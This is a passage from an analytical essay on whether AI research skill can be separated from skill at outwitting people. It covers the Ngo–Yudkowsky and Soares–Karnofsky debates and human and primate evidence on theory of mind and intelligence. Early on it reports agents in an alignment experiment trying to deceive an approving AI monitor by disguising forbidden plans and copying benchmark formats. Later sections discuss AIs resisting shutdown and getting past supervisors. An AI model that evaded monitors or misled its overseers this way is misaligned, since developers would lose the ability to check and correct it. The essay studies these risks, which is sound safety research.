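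An agent may also reason strategically when its task doesn't call for it. In Anthropic's experiment on ten alignment failures, the agents had metric-driven tasks, and an AI monitor had to approve their methods before training. In 26 of the 39 attempts at cheating, the agent just resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. But in 10 it copied a benchmark's format in the training data while trying to evade the monitor, and in 8 it tried to mislead the monitor by disguising a forbidden plan (some attempts fell into more than one group). In one of these, the agent reasoned that it could defend the forbidden data as a generic pattern if it varied the wording enough.

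That is adversary modelling, at least in a simple form. The alignment problem itself gave the agents no opponent, but they treated the monitor as one. This makes it less likely that a developer can keep strategy out of the work by choosing the right tasks, because an agent can try to outmanoeuvre its supervisor on any task that has one. These agents weren't very good at it, though. None of the attempts to copy a format or mislead the monitor produced one of the top three methods for its alignment failure.

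### Which planning steps AI agents took in 2026

In 2022, Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, described a "minimum viable product" for alignment, an AI that could do alignment research without being able to do everything else. By 2026, Leike was at Anthropic and helped run Wen and colleagues' trial, which narrowed the task but used a general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.6. Chen and colleagues did the same with a later version of that model.

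In both trials, people chose the problem, the measure of success and the rules. The agents did most of the remaining planning. They proposed methods, designed experiments, read each other's findings on a shared forum and decided what to try next.

The trials gave different results on whether people should also choose the starting directions. Wen and colleagues found that their nine agents progressed faster and scored higher when each began with a different, deliberately vague direction. Without directions, the agents soon crowded into a few approaches. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers and started a fresh run from each. These runs did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. Perhaps the newer model needed less guidance, or the survey of existing research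 that its agents read first had given them enough ideas. A vague direction also leaves an agent freer than a specific idea does.

Li and colleagues let their agent decide what to measure, and human help made a clear difference. Working alone, the agent produced a benchmark on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100, which makes it almost useless for finding out what strong models can't do. The researchers then asked for a benchmark on judging whether a reply to a peer reviewer resolves the criticism. Claude scored 83 on the version the agent made with one sentence of human direction and 66 on the version it made with detailed instructions and a selection of sources. On another benchmark, about avoiding research ideas that have already failed, the same change lowered the score only from 91 to 84. The size of the effect is uncertain because each benchmark had just ten tasks and the agent worked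 alone only once, on a subject it chose itself. Li and colleagues expect the need for human direction to change as models improve.

Success on a metric also didn't guarantee success elsewhere. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods in Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. Chen and colleagues got better results with a different approach, letting Claude Sonnet 5 choose training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, that version reached 65% on a broad audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model.

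The agents therefore chose experiments and dropped failing ideas, while people mostly decided what to study and how to measure it. Those decisions involve much of the modelling of other minds. The trials show that AI can plan a large part of alignment research in which such modelling matters little, but they can't show whether a poor strategist could plan the rest.

### Research skill and big-picture strategy

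Deciding which directions matter may be the last kind of research planning that people hand over to AI. Africa expects so, and Baig and colleagues found that models judge proposals for safety research less well than experienced researchers do. Hall and Myers found a similar gap in political economy in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (2026). The newest models design better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly fail to pick better questions.

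People often call this sort of judgement strategic. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, thinks audiences take his answers too seriously when they ask whether the field will help with alignment. In *Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes*, he argues that skill at research is only weak or moderate evidence of skill at high-level strategy, mainly because strategy gets so little feedback. Researchers can quickly learn from an experiment that they are wrong, but a mistaken view about how AI will develop over the next decade may go uncorrected for years. Strategy also requires knowledge that research doesn't, such as how governments and AI companies are likely to act. Nanda considers repeated groundbreaking research better evidence, though it is stronger evidence that someone can pursue an ambitious goal than that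 they can tell which goals will matter.

This gives the separability view some support. If feedback builds skill, training on tasks with quick results could produce an excellent experimenter with poor judgement about the distant future. But Nanda writes from experience and offers no measurements. He also uses "strategy" to mean judgement about the big picture, which is different from skill at outmanoeuvring people. A system could get plenty of feedback on that second skill. A negotiator soon learns whether the other side has accepted an offer, and a developer could easily train a chatbot on whether users do what it suggests.

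An AI without big-picture judgement would also be an incomplete research planner. People would still have to decide which directions deserve effort, which would slow the research.

### What the models know already

Yudkowsky is right that some alignment research leads into dangerous domains. Testing for deception, securing a design and persuading colleagues draw on psychology, game theory and computer security, although an AI could do much of the experimental work with little knowledge of these fields. Carlsmith accepts that the danger is a reason to use AI only for narrower work, such as finding ways to enhance human abilities. But he thinks such plans generally require developers to hold back AI capabilities very significantly.

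Carlsmith also replies that standard pretraining covers these subjects anyway. An AI working on alignment would engage with them more, but he considers the extra risk worth taking.

This is a reasonable defence of using AI for alignment research, but it doesn't help a developer who wants a poor strategist, since it assumes that the AI already knows a lot about strategy. Knowing about strategy doesn't make a model good at it, just as a model that has read every book on poker may still play badly. Giving an AI only metric-driven tasks might therefore reduce its practice at strategy, but it wouldn't remove any strategic skill the model picked up in pretraining.

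## Weighing the argument that both skills are one faculty

If research planning and strategy are one faculty, training an AI on text with no psychology, game theory or negotiation in it might not keep it bad at strategy for long. Once the AI became good enough at research, it could apply the same ability to people as soon as it learned a little about them.

Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about this in two written conversations in September 2021. Ngo said he was fairly optimistic, partly because AIs would eventually do most of the alignment work. Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to do this would have to operate in extremely dangerous domains, so it would make more sense to use AI for something else first.

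Yudkowsky later asked people not to describe any one of his replies as his main argument, because what he says depends on what the other person doubts. He also objected when Ngo's summaries had him calling things impossible. His claims were about what happens by default, with the training methods that developers are likely to find first. With those cautions, several of his replies fit together like this:

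1. Solving a hard problem means searching through many possible actions for the few that lead to a good result.
2. Such a search can work on people as well as on molecules or theorems.
3. A hard problem contains many smaller ones, and training will usually find one general way of solving them before it finds a separate method for each.
4. An AI trained to be excellent at research will therefore come close to being excellent at strategy, unless its developers do something difficult to prevent it.

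Ngo accepted much of this argument for extremely advanced AI. He doubted it would hold for the first systems able to do research beyond human ability, which are the ones a developer would want to use.

### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky compared the developer's hope to building a system that drives red cars very well but cannot drive blue ones. Leaving blue cars out of the training wouldn't achieve this. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network to improve its score, would find ways of driving red cars that work almost as well on blue ones. A developer could perhaps train the system to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still have the skill.

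The car analogy explains the one-faculty view well, but it isn't evidence for it. A car's colour doesn't affect how anyone drives it, so the analogy assumes that research and strategy differ only in ways that don't matter. Someone who thinks they differ more, as driving a car differs from sailing a boat, will expect less of the skill to carry over.

As evidence, Yudkowsky noted that people can design cars even though, unlike vision, car design has no part of the brain devoted to it. He also pointed to GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, which could do many tasks without separate training for each. The economist Robin Hanson, who had debated him years earlier, had expected AI to need training in many separate domains. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence against Hanson's view, but thought it was also evidence against Yudkowsky's, since GPT-3 could reason about many things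 while hardly pursuing goals. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 relied on an enormous number of shallow, memorized patterns.

Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether an AI could be safer because it only answers questions. Ngo imagined a planner that receives a hypothetical situation and a goal, then writes a plan for people to read. Yudkowsky granted that this might be somewhat safer, but someone could describe the real world to the planner as if it were hypothetical, and the same machinery would produce a plan that works there. For alignment research, such a planner would be a capable strategist with no aims of its own. That may be worth having, but some developers hope for an AI that is poor at strategy.

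Ngo then asked whether training could produce a system that spends 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that if a system can design molecular machines, 1% of its thinking is plenty to work out how to kill its operators. His reply shows why a developer can't rely on the ratio between the two skills. A system could be a hundred times better at research than at strategy and still be good enough at strategy to get past its supervisors.

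### From proving theorems to aligning AI

The two men agreed that some intellectual work is safer than other work. They compared kinds of research and ranked them roughly. Each task in this table requires things that the tasks above it do not.

| Task | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Proving a theorem that someone else has stated | A search for a proof, which a computer can check |
| Explaining data that the AI did not gather | Hypotheses about the real world, and usually people who have to understand and judge the answer |
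| Designing experiments | Planning which actions will have different results depending on which hypothesis is true |
| Alignment research | Writing AI code and modelling human psychology in great detail |

Yudkowsky thought an AI might be able to prove theorems without having a dangerous mind. Proving theorems does involve goals, because mathematicians prove smaller results on the way to larger ones. But he thought an AI could perhaps prove something slightly beyond human reach by memorizing a vast number of shallow patterns through self-play and searching very deeply. His example was the ABC conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of three numbers when two add up to the third. He said that if a computer-checkable proof could somehow save the world, he would switch to working on that at once.

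Yudkowsky considered explaining existing data a little more dangerous. An AI that studies results from a particle collider it neither built nor ran has to model the real world, but its actions don't affect what it observes. An AI that designs experiments does affect what it observes and has to choose actions for their consequences, which he described as planning and as calculating the value of information.

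This is research planning, and it doesn't require an opponent, though people may have to judge the results. So the ladder has a place for an AI that plans experiments well without modeling anyone. Yudkowsky objects that such an AI would probably be very close to one that does model people, and that the work he thought could save the world is further down the table.

Ngo saw these differences as matters of degree. For instance, good science requires much less influence over the world than running a company does, and an AI might have only a little ability to plan that influence. Yudkowsky replied that the amount matters less than the facilities needed to do any of it. In the sixteenth century, making one mRNA vaccine would have been almost as hard as making a million, because nobody had the necessary science or equipment.

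The mathematics of planning suggests that research planning and strategy are partly the same skill. An AI that can plan experiments already has most of what strategy needs, because both rely on search, but it may lack the models of other agents that strategy also requires.

### What training would have to reward

Ngo argued that human brains are a poor guide because evolution optimized them for things like gaining power over other members of the tribe, but barely for science. He concluded that building an AI as good at science as Einstein should be much easier than building one equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but expected that people who didn't understand what the two abilities have in common would overestimate how far they could push the scientific ability without also getting the strategic ability.

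His account of human evolution was meant to show this. Once early humans were reasonably intelligent, outwitting each other became a large part of reproductive success. That required modeling other people, and the same ability let them model themselves, which helped make their thinking more general. Much later, people used this general ability to develop nuclear power, although evolution had never selected for skill at building reactors.

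If this account is right, training in strategy transferred to science. Developers worry about transfer from science to strategy, which might be weaker. In Yudkowsky's account, competition with other people did much to make thought general, and an AI trained only on physics experiments would face no such competition. An AI trained on alignment research would face some, however, if the research involved testing systems that try to deceive the tester.

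Ngo also pointed out that children don't inherit what their parents know. The genome is too small to hold that knowledge, so each child has to learn about the world from scratch, and evolution favoured brains that could learn almost anything. Developers can store what a network has learned and build on it, so training may put less pressure on AI to be general. Yudkowsky agreed that the genome's limited capacity, known as the genomic bottleneck, is one reason people generalize so well.

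Some abilities may require training of their own. Ngo thought an AI scientist could have very little self-awareness, meaning knowledge that it is an AI and that developers are training it. Almost every organism models itself, but he expected this to be hard to learn by accident. Yudkowsky replied that whether science requires a self-model is a separate question from whether training would produce something so close to one that a slight advantage would be enough for training to complete it.

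Ngo said much the same about staying coherent over long periods. An AI trained on experiments that last a few hours or days might analyse the results brilliantly but lose track of what it was doing after a week, because nothing in its training rewarded long-term memory. Yudkowsky responded with the example of Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he remembered it, trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then worked on about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by a tenfold increase, but a hundredfold one would have surprised him a little. In any case, an AI that forgets its purpose after a week would be bad at both scheming and planning long research programmes.

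Yudkowsky said that people who don't know what theorem-proving involves will imagine that it has less in common with manipulating people than it does. Ngo replied that when we don't know how different abilities work, we also tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears, for example, might assume that any conscious creature must be able to both see and hear. Both points are about how ignorance distorts people's estimates, and neither shows which abilities share machinery.

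Ngo's most useful suggestion was probably to measure how much extra reward an AI that designs molecular machines would get in training from starting to model humans, compared with getting better at engineering. If the extra reward is tiny, training will mostly improve the engineering. Yudkowsky replied that humans didn't learn nuclear engineering by being rewarded for it, so a general skill can develop as a by-product. But the measurement would still be informative about alignment research, where modelling people may earn a large reward if humans judge the work.

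### The habits that difficult research may require

In late 2022, Soares made a more detailed argument about how training might produce a dangerous researcher. Holden Karnofsky summarized their exchange in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023), and Soares reviewed the summary.

The argument depends on convergent instrumental subgoals, which are aims that help with almost any final goal. Agents with very different final goals would therefore tend to adopt them. Karnofsky's examples are keeping options open, gaining control of widely useful resources, and not being turned off. MIRI's example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, which would still benefit from improving itself, controlling resources, and persuading its programmers that it was friendly.

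Karnofsky proposed a training method he thought was fairly safe, and Soares tried to show how it could fail. Developers would train a network about 1,000 times the size of GPT-3 to predict text until it had the raw ability to do alignment research. They would then use a small amount of reinforcement learning, perhaps ten attempts, to make it act exactly as a particular researcher would. Both thought a perfect imitation of that researcher would be safe.

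Soares expected the imitation to be imperfect in a dangerous way. A model imitating a researcher called Alice would first learn simple regularities, such as her favourite colour or her habit of examining neurons one by one. But once Alice has examined every neuron in a network, she has to decide what to do next in a situation that nobody has been in before. In Karnofsky's summary, a model that has learned only simple regularities would do something that looks like Alice's work but makes no progress, such as examining the first neuron again.

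To do better, the model would need the habits Alice relies on when she is stuck. She removes obstacles, learns things that may be useful later, keeps her options open and asks what she was trying to achieve. These are convergent instrumental subgoals, and Soares thought useful research beyond the training data would require them.

Soares considered re-examining one's goals especially hard to keep within limits. A person who asks why they are pursuing a project sometimes concludes that they want something different from what they had always thought. He argued that an AI would develop new concepts and ways of thinking, as people often do in research, and might end up with aims that its developers never intended, even without rewriting its own code.

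Alice's behaviour reveals less about her values than about her methods. She doesn't do terrible things such as murdering strangers for their money, but neither would an intelligent person with awful aims, because it would be a bad plan. Soares argued that a model could therefore predict Alice quite well while being wrong about what she values, but could not predict her best research without learning how she gets past obstacles. If the model learned her methods imperfectly, failure would also tend to correct them, while nothing similar would correct its values.

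Soares was about 85% confident in all this. Karnofsky thought it was possible but much less likely. He pictured creative intellectual work as depending less on such habits, and thought an AI could be "dumb in many ways" and not very reflective yet still do excellent alignment research. He also thought a realistic amount of training might be enough to teach an AI not to do anything egregiously harmful.

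Neither Soares nor Karnofsky had much evidence. Soares's confidence came from a mental game in which one player proposes a way for the AI to go wrong and the other names training data that would have prevented it. He expected to win if they played. Karnofsky relied partly on conversations with machine learning researchers who seemed to understand the intuition and reject it, though he wasn't sure they had understood it.

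An alignment researcher who commented on the exchange agreed that researchers have to reconsider their goals but thought this was less central than Soares did. The commenter had once spent several weeks trying to prove a mathematical claim that turned out to be false, and then had to ask what the claim had been for and how else to get the same benefit. The commenter thought that competent researchers make this kind of change fairly quickly, and that most of the difficulty is in finding a useful idea among an enormous number of possible ones. If so, an AI could perhaps do much of this search while people decided when to change direction.

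The same commenter saw how the habit of asking how else it could get what it wants could make an AI dangerous. If developers ask such an AI to make a system that always accepts correction, and this turns out to be impossible as they described it, the AI may look for a loophole in the request. A later review of the discussion argued in Soares's favour that even purely mental work requires a planner to choose what to think about and to reflect on its methods.

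Soares's argument is mostly about one part of strategic reasoning, pursuing aims over a long period. It doesn't show that a planner learns to model other people by doing research. An AI could treat its supervisors as obstacles without knowing what they were thinking.

### Whether research is like chess

In *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (2024), Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett reached a similar conclusion by looking at the task. They consider research on the scale of the Manhattan Project or curing cancer, and they put useful alignment research in this category. They argue that nobody can list the necessary steps in advance, so people have to specify the outcome they want. The obstacles are too numerous and varied for an AI to have memorized a response to each, so it has to invent new responses that still lead to the outcome.

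Gillen and Barnett conclude that such an AI would be approximately consequentialist, meaning that it takes actions to achieve particular outcomes. In their definition, a consequentialist goal depends only on how the world turns out. If *A* is what the AI does, *W* is the later state of the world and *G* is success, then

$$P(G \mid W, A) = P(G \mid W)$$

We can judge whether the AI succeeded from the later state of the world alone, without knowing what the AI did. A rule like "always act kindly" is different, because we would need to know how the AI behaved along the way. Gillen and Barnett claim only that current training methods are unlikely to produce a safe AI scientist, not that one is impossible in principle.

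One reader objected that research may be more like chess. A strong chess program searches hard for winning moves, but it doesn't try to stop anyone from turning it off, because its search covers only the game. Developers might likewise reward an AI for good scientific answers without rewarding it for what happens when people use them. Such an AI could design a fusion rocket from general principles and not care whether anyone built it. The reader also thought this kind of AI would be simpler for training to produce, since predicting the future of the whole world is a complicated way to solve a problem that doesn't require it.

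Gillen and Barnett agreed with the objector about chess and formal proofs, where people can write down exactly what counts as a solution, but replied that other research is different. We judge a rocket design by whether the rocket would fly, and a cancer treatment by whether patients would recover. Experiments involve acting on the world, and human judges reward findings they expect to be useful. The objector conceded that an AI doing every part of science, including experiments, would be dangerous, but thought that one that only developed theories need not be.

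Chess programs are also a good example of limited strategic skill. They represent an opponent's possible replies and plan many moves ahead, but they can't negotiate or lie. So a system can search for ways to beat an opponent without being able to outwit people. But a chess program has a complete list of legal moves, which alignment research lacks. Even when researchers gave AI agents a score to improve, some agents tried to mislead the monitor that had to approve their methods.

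### The argument in 2025

Soares's essay *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* connected long tasks with goals more directly. AI systems were poor at long, difficult projects and showed little sign of wanting anything, and he claimed that these were more or less the same fact. To complete a long project, an agent has to keep pursuing its target when obstacles appear, and from the outside this looks like wanting. He added that the agent need not want what its training rewarded. Evolution rewarded humans for having descendants, but people ended up wanting good meals and warm nights.

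Yudkowsky and Soares include this argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's online resources for Chapter 3 define an AI as wanting something if it reliably steers towards certain outcomes, anticipates obstacles and adapts to change. This definition leaves open whether AI has feelings. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that building AIs able to do sufficiently impressive things will tend to make those AIs want things.

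*The Road to Wanting*, another part of the book's online supplement, explains this with a series of increasingly flexible systems. A thermostat keeps a house at a comfortable temperature, but it will run the heater indefinitely if its thermometer gets stuck on a low reading. A digger wasp checks its burrow before dragging a cricket inside. When the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches during each inspection, one wasp repeated the routine forty times. In another colony, a wasp seemed to catch on after two or three repetitions and dragged the cricket straight in.

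Yudkowsky and Soares argue that systems perform better as they move from fixed routines towards predicting the results of their actions and looking for actions with good results. A driver who has learned a street map can reach more places than one who has memorized a list of turns. They also think this change is gradual and even a little planning is useful. A gradual change is compatible with Ngo's hope that developers could stop at an AI with enough planning for research but too little to take over, but it doesn't determine how much research such an AI could do.

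Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic on that question, according to the passage from their book quoted in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a 2025 reply. They think a merely human-level AI could not solve the alignment problem, and that an AI cleverer than humanity's geniuses might, but nobody could trust it until the problem was solved. In terms of the two thresholds, they think AI systems reach *s*, the level of strategic skill at which they can get past their supervisors, before *r*, the level at which their alignment research is good enough.

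The reply puts *r* much lower. Its author thinks agents that developers can trust with roughly year-long research tasks would be enough. Developers could run a great many copies at high speed. The agents would help align a slightly more capable successor, which would do the same for the next one, so no system would have to align one far more capable than itself.

A commenter on the reply thought that a year of valuable research would probably require general reasoning, because people use it constantly to work out why a project isn't succeeding. An AI that can reason about anything can also reason about why it is doing the research and what else it could do. The commenter accepted that less capable agents might produce many routine studies, but doubted that these would be enough to solve alignment.

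However, the reply doesn't depend on the agents being poor strategists. Its author expects them to follow instructions when a new research task resembles their training tasks, which is a claim about their disposition. If they do, developers may be able to use AI for alignment research even if research planning and strategy are one faculty.

### What success in mathematics can show

In 2021, neither Ngo nor Yudkowsky ruled out an AI that was superhuman at proving theorems yet harmless. Ngo's intuition was that an AI could far surpass humans at mathematics without having goals about the real world. Yudkowsky thought this might be possible with a narrow system that combined memorized patterns and deep search. AI has since become very strong at mathematics, but through a different kind of system from the one he described.

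When a general language model proves a difficult theorem, the proof is evidence that *R* is high but almost no evidence about *S*. Such models learn about persuasion, negotiation and deceit from the same pretraining that teaches them mathematics, so the proof doesn't show that a model can have research skill without strategic skill. To support the separability view, someone would have to show that the same models remain poor strategists after a determined attempt to elicit better strategy.

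Success in mathematics does not confirm the one-faculty view either. Even if these models turn out to be good strategists, they may have learned strategy from text about people rather than from mathematics. An AI trained on mathematics alone would be a better test. Ngo had in mind a system that understood mathematics more deeply than people do, and perhaps nothing else. If an AI reached this level and then learned to outwit people unusually fast, that would be good evidence for Yudkowsky's argument, while having to learn about people as slowly as any beginner would be good evidence against it.

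Proving theorems is also the least dangerous task on the 2021 ladder. An AI that proves a theorem someone else has stated doesn't have to choose the problem, design an experiment or persuade anyone that the answer is right.

In 2023, Karnofsky proposed a test based on alignment research. He thought Soares should change his mind somewhat if AIs trained roughly as they were then became the main contributors to serious alignment papers, while still seeming silly in other ways and without causing a disaster. Karnofsky said he would move towards Soares's view if AIs were often the lead authors of papers as interesting as an average one in *Science* or *Nature* but produced nothing comparable on alignment.

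By 2026, agents had found effective ways to address some alignment failures when people gave them the problem and a way to score solutions. But when models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff considered none of them useful. Soares could point to that failure as a sign that the more open-ended part of alignment research requires a more dangerous ability. A simpler explanation is that training works less well when nobody can easily check the answer.

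## Checking whether the two skills go together in people and animals

Ngo, Yudkowsky and Soares argued mostly from intuition, but there is also indirect data on how related skills go together in people and other primates. The data is indirect because the main studies don't test the same people on both strategic reasoning and research planning. Researchers measure strategic reasoning with theory-of-mind tests or simple games against an opponent. The closest substitute for a test of research planning is usually a test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning, although someone can be quick at puzzles and still choose poor experiments.

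Each kind of evidence helps with a different question. Correlations between test scores help show whether people who are good at one skill tend to be good at the other. Studies of brain injuries help show whether the two skills depend on separate mechanisms. Brain imaging is weaker evidence of this, because it shows only which regions are active during a task, and the task may not need all of them. Watching the same people play several games shows whether they have a stable strategic skill at all, and comparisons between species suggest which abilities evolved together.

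### How to read a correlation

A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the scores have no straight-line relationship. Squaring *r* gives the share of variance (the spread in people's scores) that the two sets have in common.

Fe, Gill and Prowse (2020), in *Cognitive Skills, Strategic Sophistication, and Life Outcomes*, tested 730 children aged five to twelve in Santander, Spain. The children listened to stories and answered questions about what the characters believed or wanted, including what one character thought another believed. They also took Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard test of fluid intelligence in which they picked the missing piece of a visual pattern. The age-adjusted correlation between the two scores was 0.28, so the tests shared only about 8% of their variance (0.28 squared).

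With a correlation this weak, many children could do well on one task and poorly on the other. If both scores follow a bell curve, a child who does better on the puzzles than about 98% of the others would have a 28% chance of being below average on the stories. That chance would be 50% if the correlation were zero, and less than 1% if it were 0.8.

The Spanish result is typical. Fe and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 77 results in which the correlation between theory of mind and intelligence was 0.24. In a large group of English eight-year-olds, they found a correlation of 0.21 between IQ and recognizing emotions in faces.

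These low correlations seem to support the separability view, but poor tests can also produce them. Random errors in either test pull *r* towards zero. A test may also measure several things, only some of which are related to what the other test measures.

### Whether theory of mind is one ability

Navarro (2022), in *What is theory of mind*, examined whether theory-of-mind tests measure anything beyond intelligence. The study analysed the scores of 203 American adults on nine online tests, three each of theory of mind, fluid intelligence, and crystallized intelligence, which is acquired knowledge such as vocabulary.

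In one of the theory-of-mind tests, a "director" stands behind a set of shelves and asks for an object, such as the small cup. The participant has to ignore any cup that the director can't see. Another test shows photographs of people's eyes and asks what each person is feeling. The third asks participants to find remarks in short stories that could upset one of the characters. The correlations were:

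| | Eyes | Stories | Director | Raven's matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | – | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Stories | 0.24 | – | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Director | 0.17 | 0.18 | – | 0.32 |

Each theory-of-mind test correlated more strongly with the pattern puzzles than with either of the other theory-of-mind tests. Measurement error doesn't explain this, because the standard correction for it raises both kinds of correlation. The correlation between the eyes and director tests rises from 0.17 to about 0.25, and the correlation between the eyes test and the puzzles rises from 0.41 to about 0.54.

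Navarro then compared statistical models that explained the scores by one, two or three underlying abilities. The model with one ability fitted badly. A model with a separate theory-of-mind ability fitted about as well as one that grouped the theory-of-mind tests with fluid intelligence. The model with three abilities at first produced correlations above 1, which are impossible, so Navarro had to let the eyes test count towards both theory of mind and fluid intelligence.

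Navarro concluded that theory of mind is distinct from intelligence but probably consists of several abilities. The evidence that it consists of several abilities is stronger than the evidence that it is distinct from intelligence, because the model without a separate theory of mind did almost as well. An earlier conference abstract, *Weak Psychometric Properties in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Navarro Garcia and Conway, 2021), described theory-of-mind tests as largely overlapping with other cognitive abilities.

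The correlation of 0.28 among the Spanish children is weak evidence of a separate faculty, because two tests that are both supposed to measure theory of mind can correlate even less.

A strong general factor wouldn't prove the one-faculty view either, because it could be a summary of many overlapping skills, much as a price index summarizes prices without causing them. Navarro, Goring and Conway (2021) write in *The Relationship between Theory of Mind and Intelligence* that most statistical models do treat general intelligence as a cause of performance on many tasks, including theory-of-mind tasks.

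### Predicting how children play

Fe and colleagues also had the Spanish children play games for tokens, which they could exchange for small rewards. In one game, two children each asked for between one and six tokens and received what they asked for. A child who asked for exactly one fewer than the other got ten extra tokens. A level-0 player asks for six, a level-1 player asks for five, and players at higher levels ask for fewer. Asking for five earned the most on average against the children's actual choices.

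Both abilities helped a little. Children chose five 19% of the time. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on theory of mind chose it about 1.7 percentage points more often, and those who scored one standard deviation higher on the puzzles chose it about 1.9 points more often. The theory-of-mind result was only marginally significant, but it was clearer when Fe and colleagues compared children above and below the median for their age, who differed by five points.

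A second game was about intentions. One child chose between two ways of dividing ten tokens, and the other could then give one token back. One option was always an even split. The alternative was for the first child to keep eight tokens in one version of the game, which made the even split generous, and only two in the other, which made it selfish. A child who received five tokens therefore had more reason to give one back in the first version.

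Children with better theory of mind were more likely to make this distinction. An increase of one standard deviation in theory of mind widened the difference between the two versions by 14 percentage points, while the same increase in puzzle scores widened it by less than one point. The comparison includes only the 207 children who received an even split.

This dissociation appeared in a game with very simple rules, which required little fluid intelligence. In the more complicated token game, reasoning ability helped too. Getting past a laboratory's security is probably more like the token game, since it takes both calculation and an understanding of what people intend.

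The two abilities also change separately to some extent. Fe and colleagues found that higher spending on English primary schools improved pupils' theory of mind, mainly among those from better-off families, but found no evidence that it improved cognitive ability. They also cite a meta-analysis in which theory of mind declined faster in old age than performance on comparable tasks that didn't involve other minds.

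### The same players in different games

If strategic skill is a stable trait, someone who reasons deeply in one game should also do so in another. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2014), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, tested this with 116 students at Ohio State University, who played ten games without learning the results as they went.

Four of the ten games were undercutting games, in which players generally won $10 by choosing a number exactly one lower than their opponent's. The other six were guessing games. Each player had a range of permitted numbers and a multiplier, such as 0.7, and earned more the closer their guess was to the opponent's guess times that multiplier. Georganas and colleagues estimated each student's level of reasoning and calculated how often it stayed the same from one game to another.

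| Comparison | Same level | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Undercutting games with guessing games | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| One undercutting game with another | 57.6% | 26.3% |
| One guessing game with another | 34.7% | 31.1% |

A student's level in the undercutting games didn't help predict their level in the guessing games. Students didn't consistently keep their rank relative to each other either. When Georganas and colleagues compared students in pairs, 25.0% of pairs swapped order between the two kinds of game, 22.7% kept the same order, and the rest tied at least once.

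The students had also taken five short quizzes. Neither the IQ quiz nor the memory quiz predicted anyone's level. A test of reading emotions from eyes predicted level in the undercutting games, but not in the guessing games. In the undercutting games, students at the two lowest levels tended to score worse on it. The only quiz that predicted expected earnings had three questions with tempting wrong answers. In the guessing games, students at level 2 scored higher on this quiz than students at lower or higher levels. Level 2 was also the most profitable level because so many opponents were at level 1. A good strategist thinks one step further than the opponent, because a player who goes further than that can lose money.

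The students may have had a stable skill that their estimated levels didn't capture. Only 14% of choices in the guessing games exactly matched the prediction for any level from 1 upwards, compared with 49% in an earlier experiment that used similar games but gave longer instructions and tested participants' understanding. Georganas and colleagues suspect that people have several ways of thinking about games, and that the situation determines which one they use. If AI systems are similar, a poor result in one game wouldn't show that a system is a poor strategist in general.

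The correlation also depends on how strategic ability is measured. *Assessing Actual Strategic Behavior to Construct a Measure of Strategic Ability* counts reasoning, planning and reaching goals among the abilities that help a player succeed. Scores on a test that rewards these abilities will probably correlate somewhat with research planning, even if the people taking it vary widely in how well they understand opponents.

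### Injuries that spare one skill

Executive functions are the mental processes that control attention, hold information in mind and switch between tasks. Anyone running a series of experiments uses them constantly. If theory of mind depended on them completely, an injury that damaged one should always damage the other.

*On the (lack of) association between theory of mind and executive functions* describes a patient, G.T., who had a rare stroke affecting the middle of both frontal lobes. She had marked problems with executive function, but could still work out what other people thought and felt. The paper's own study found no association between the two abilities in healthy adults.

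G.T.'s case is the opposite of what a developer wants, which is good planning without social skill. Some evidence from multiple sclerosis is closer to that. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in multiple sclerosis* reports that patients did worse than healthy people on executive tests and on a test of noticing when someone has said something tactless. After the researchers adjusted for fluid intelligence, only the difference on the tactless-remarks test was still significant. The same group reports broadly similar results for patients with frontal injuries, Parkinson's disease and several other conditions.

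These are averages for groups of patients, and they don't show that anyone was an excellent planner with poor theory of mind. Fluid intelligence also didn't explain the patients' problems with multitasking. According to *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia*, multitasking tests measure the ability to choose and maintain higher-order goals. Using that ability seems more like managing a research programme than completing visual patterns does, so fluid intelligence may be a poor proxy for research planning.

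Fe and colleagues cite evidence that autistic children who fail the false-belief test have a specific difficulty with theory of mind rather than a general lack of cognitive ability. The evidence comes from comparing false-belief tests with tests such as the false-photograph test. In a false-belief test, a child has to say where someone will look for an object that was moved without that person's knowledge. In a false-photograph test, the child has to say where the object appears in a picture taken before it was moved. Both tests require similar reasoning about something out of date, but only the false-belief test is about a mind.

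Other injuries suggest a closer connection. *Neuroimaging and Psychometric Assessment of Mild Cognitive Impairment After Traumatic Brain Injury* reports that after a head injury, people with worse theory of mind also tend to have worse working memory, mental flexibility and self-control. Some of their difficulty understanding other people may come from executive or language problems, though according to the review, some of it is probably independent of them. A blow to the head can damage several brain regions at once, so two skills may decline together without depending on each other.

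*Social Cognition Deficits*, a review of research on stroke and related diseases, adds that patients with frontal damage may fail belief tests without having a problem with theory of mind itself, because following a story about who believes what also takes memory and attention. Overall, the patient studies support a partial separation. The paper on healthy adults describes a review of 24 of these studies, which concluded that theory of mind and executive function are distinct but may share some mechanisms.

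### Active regions and necessary ones

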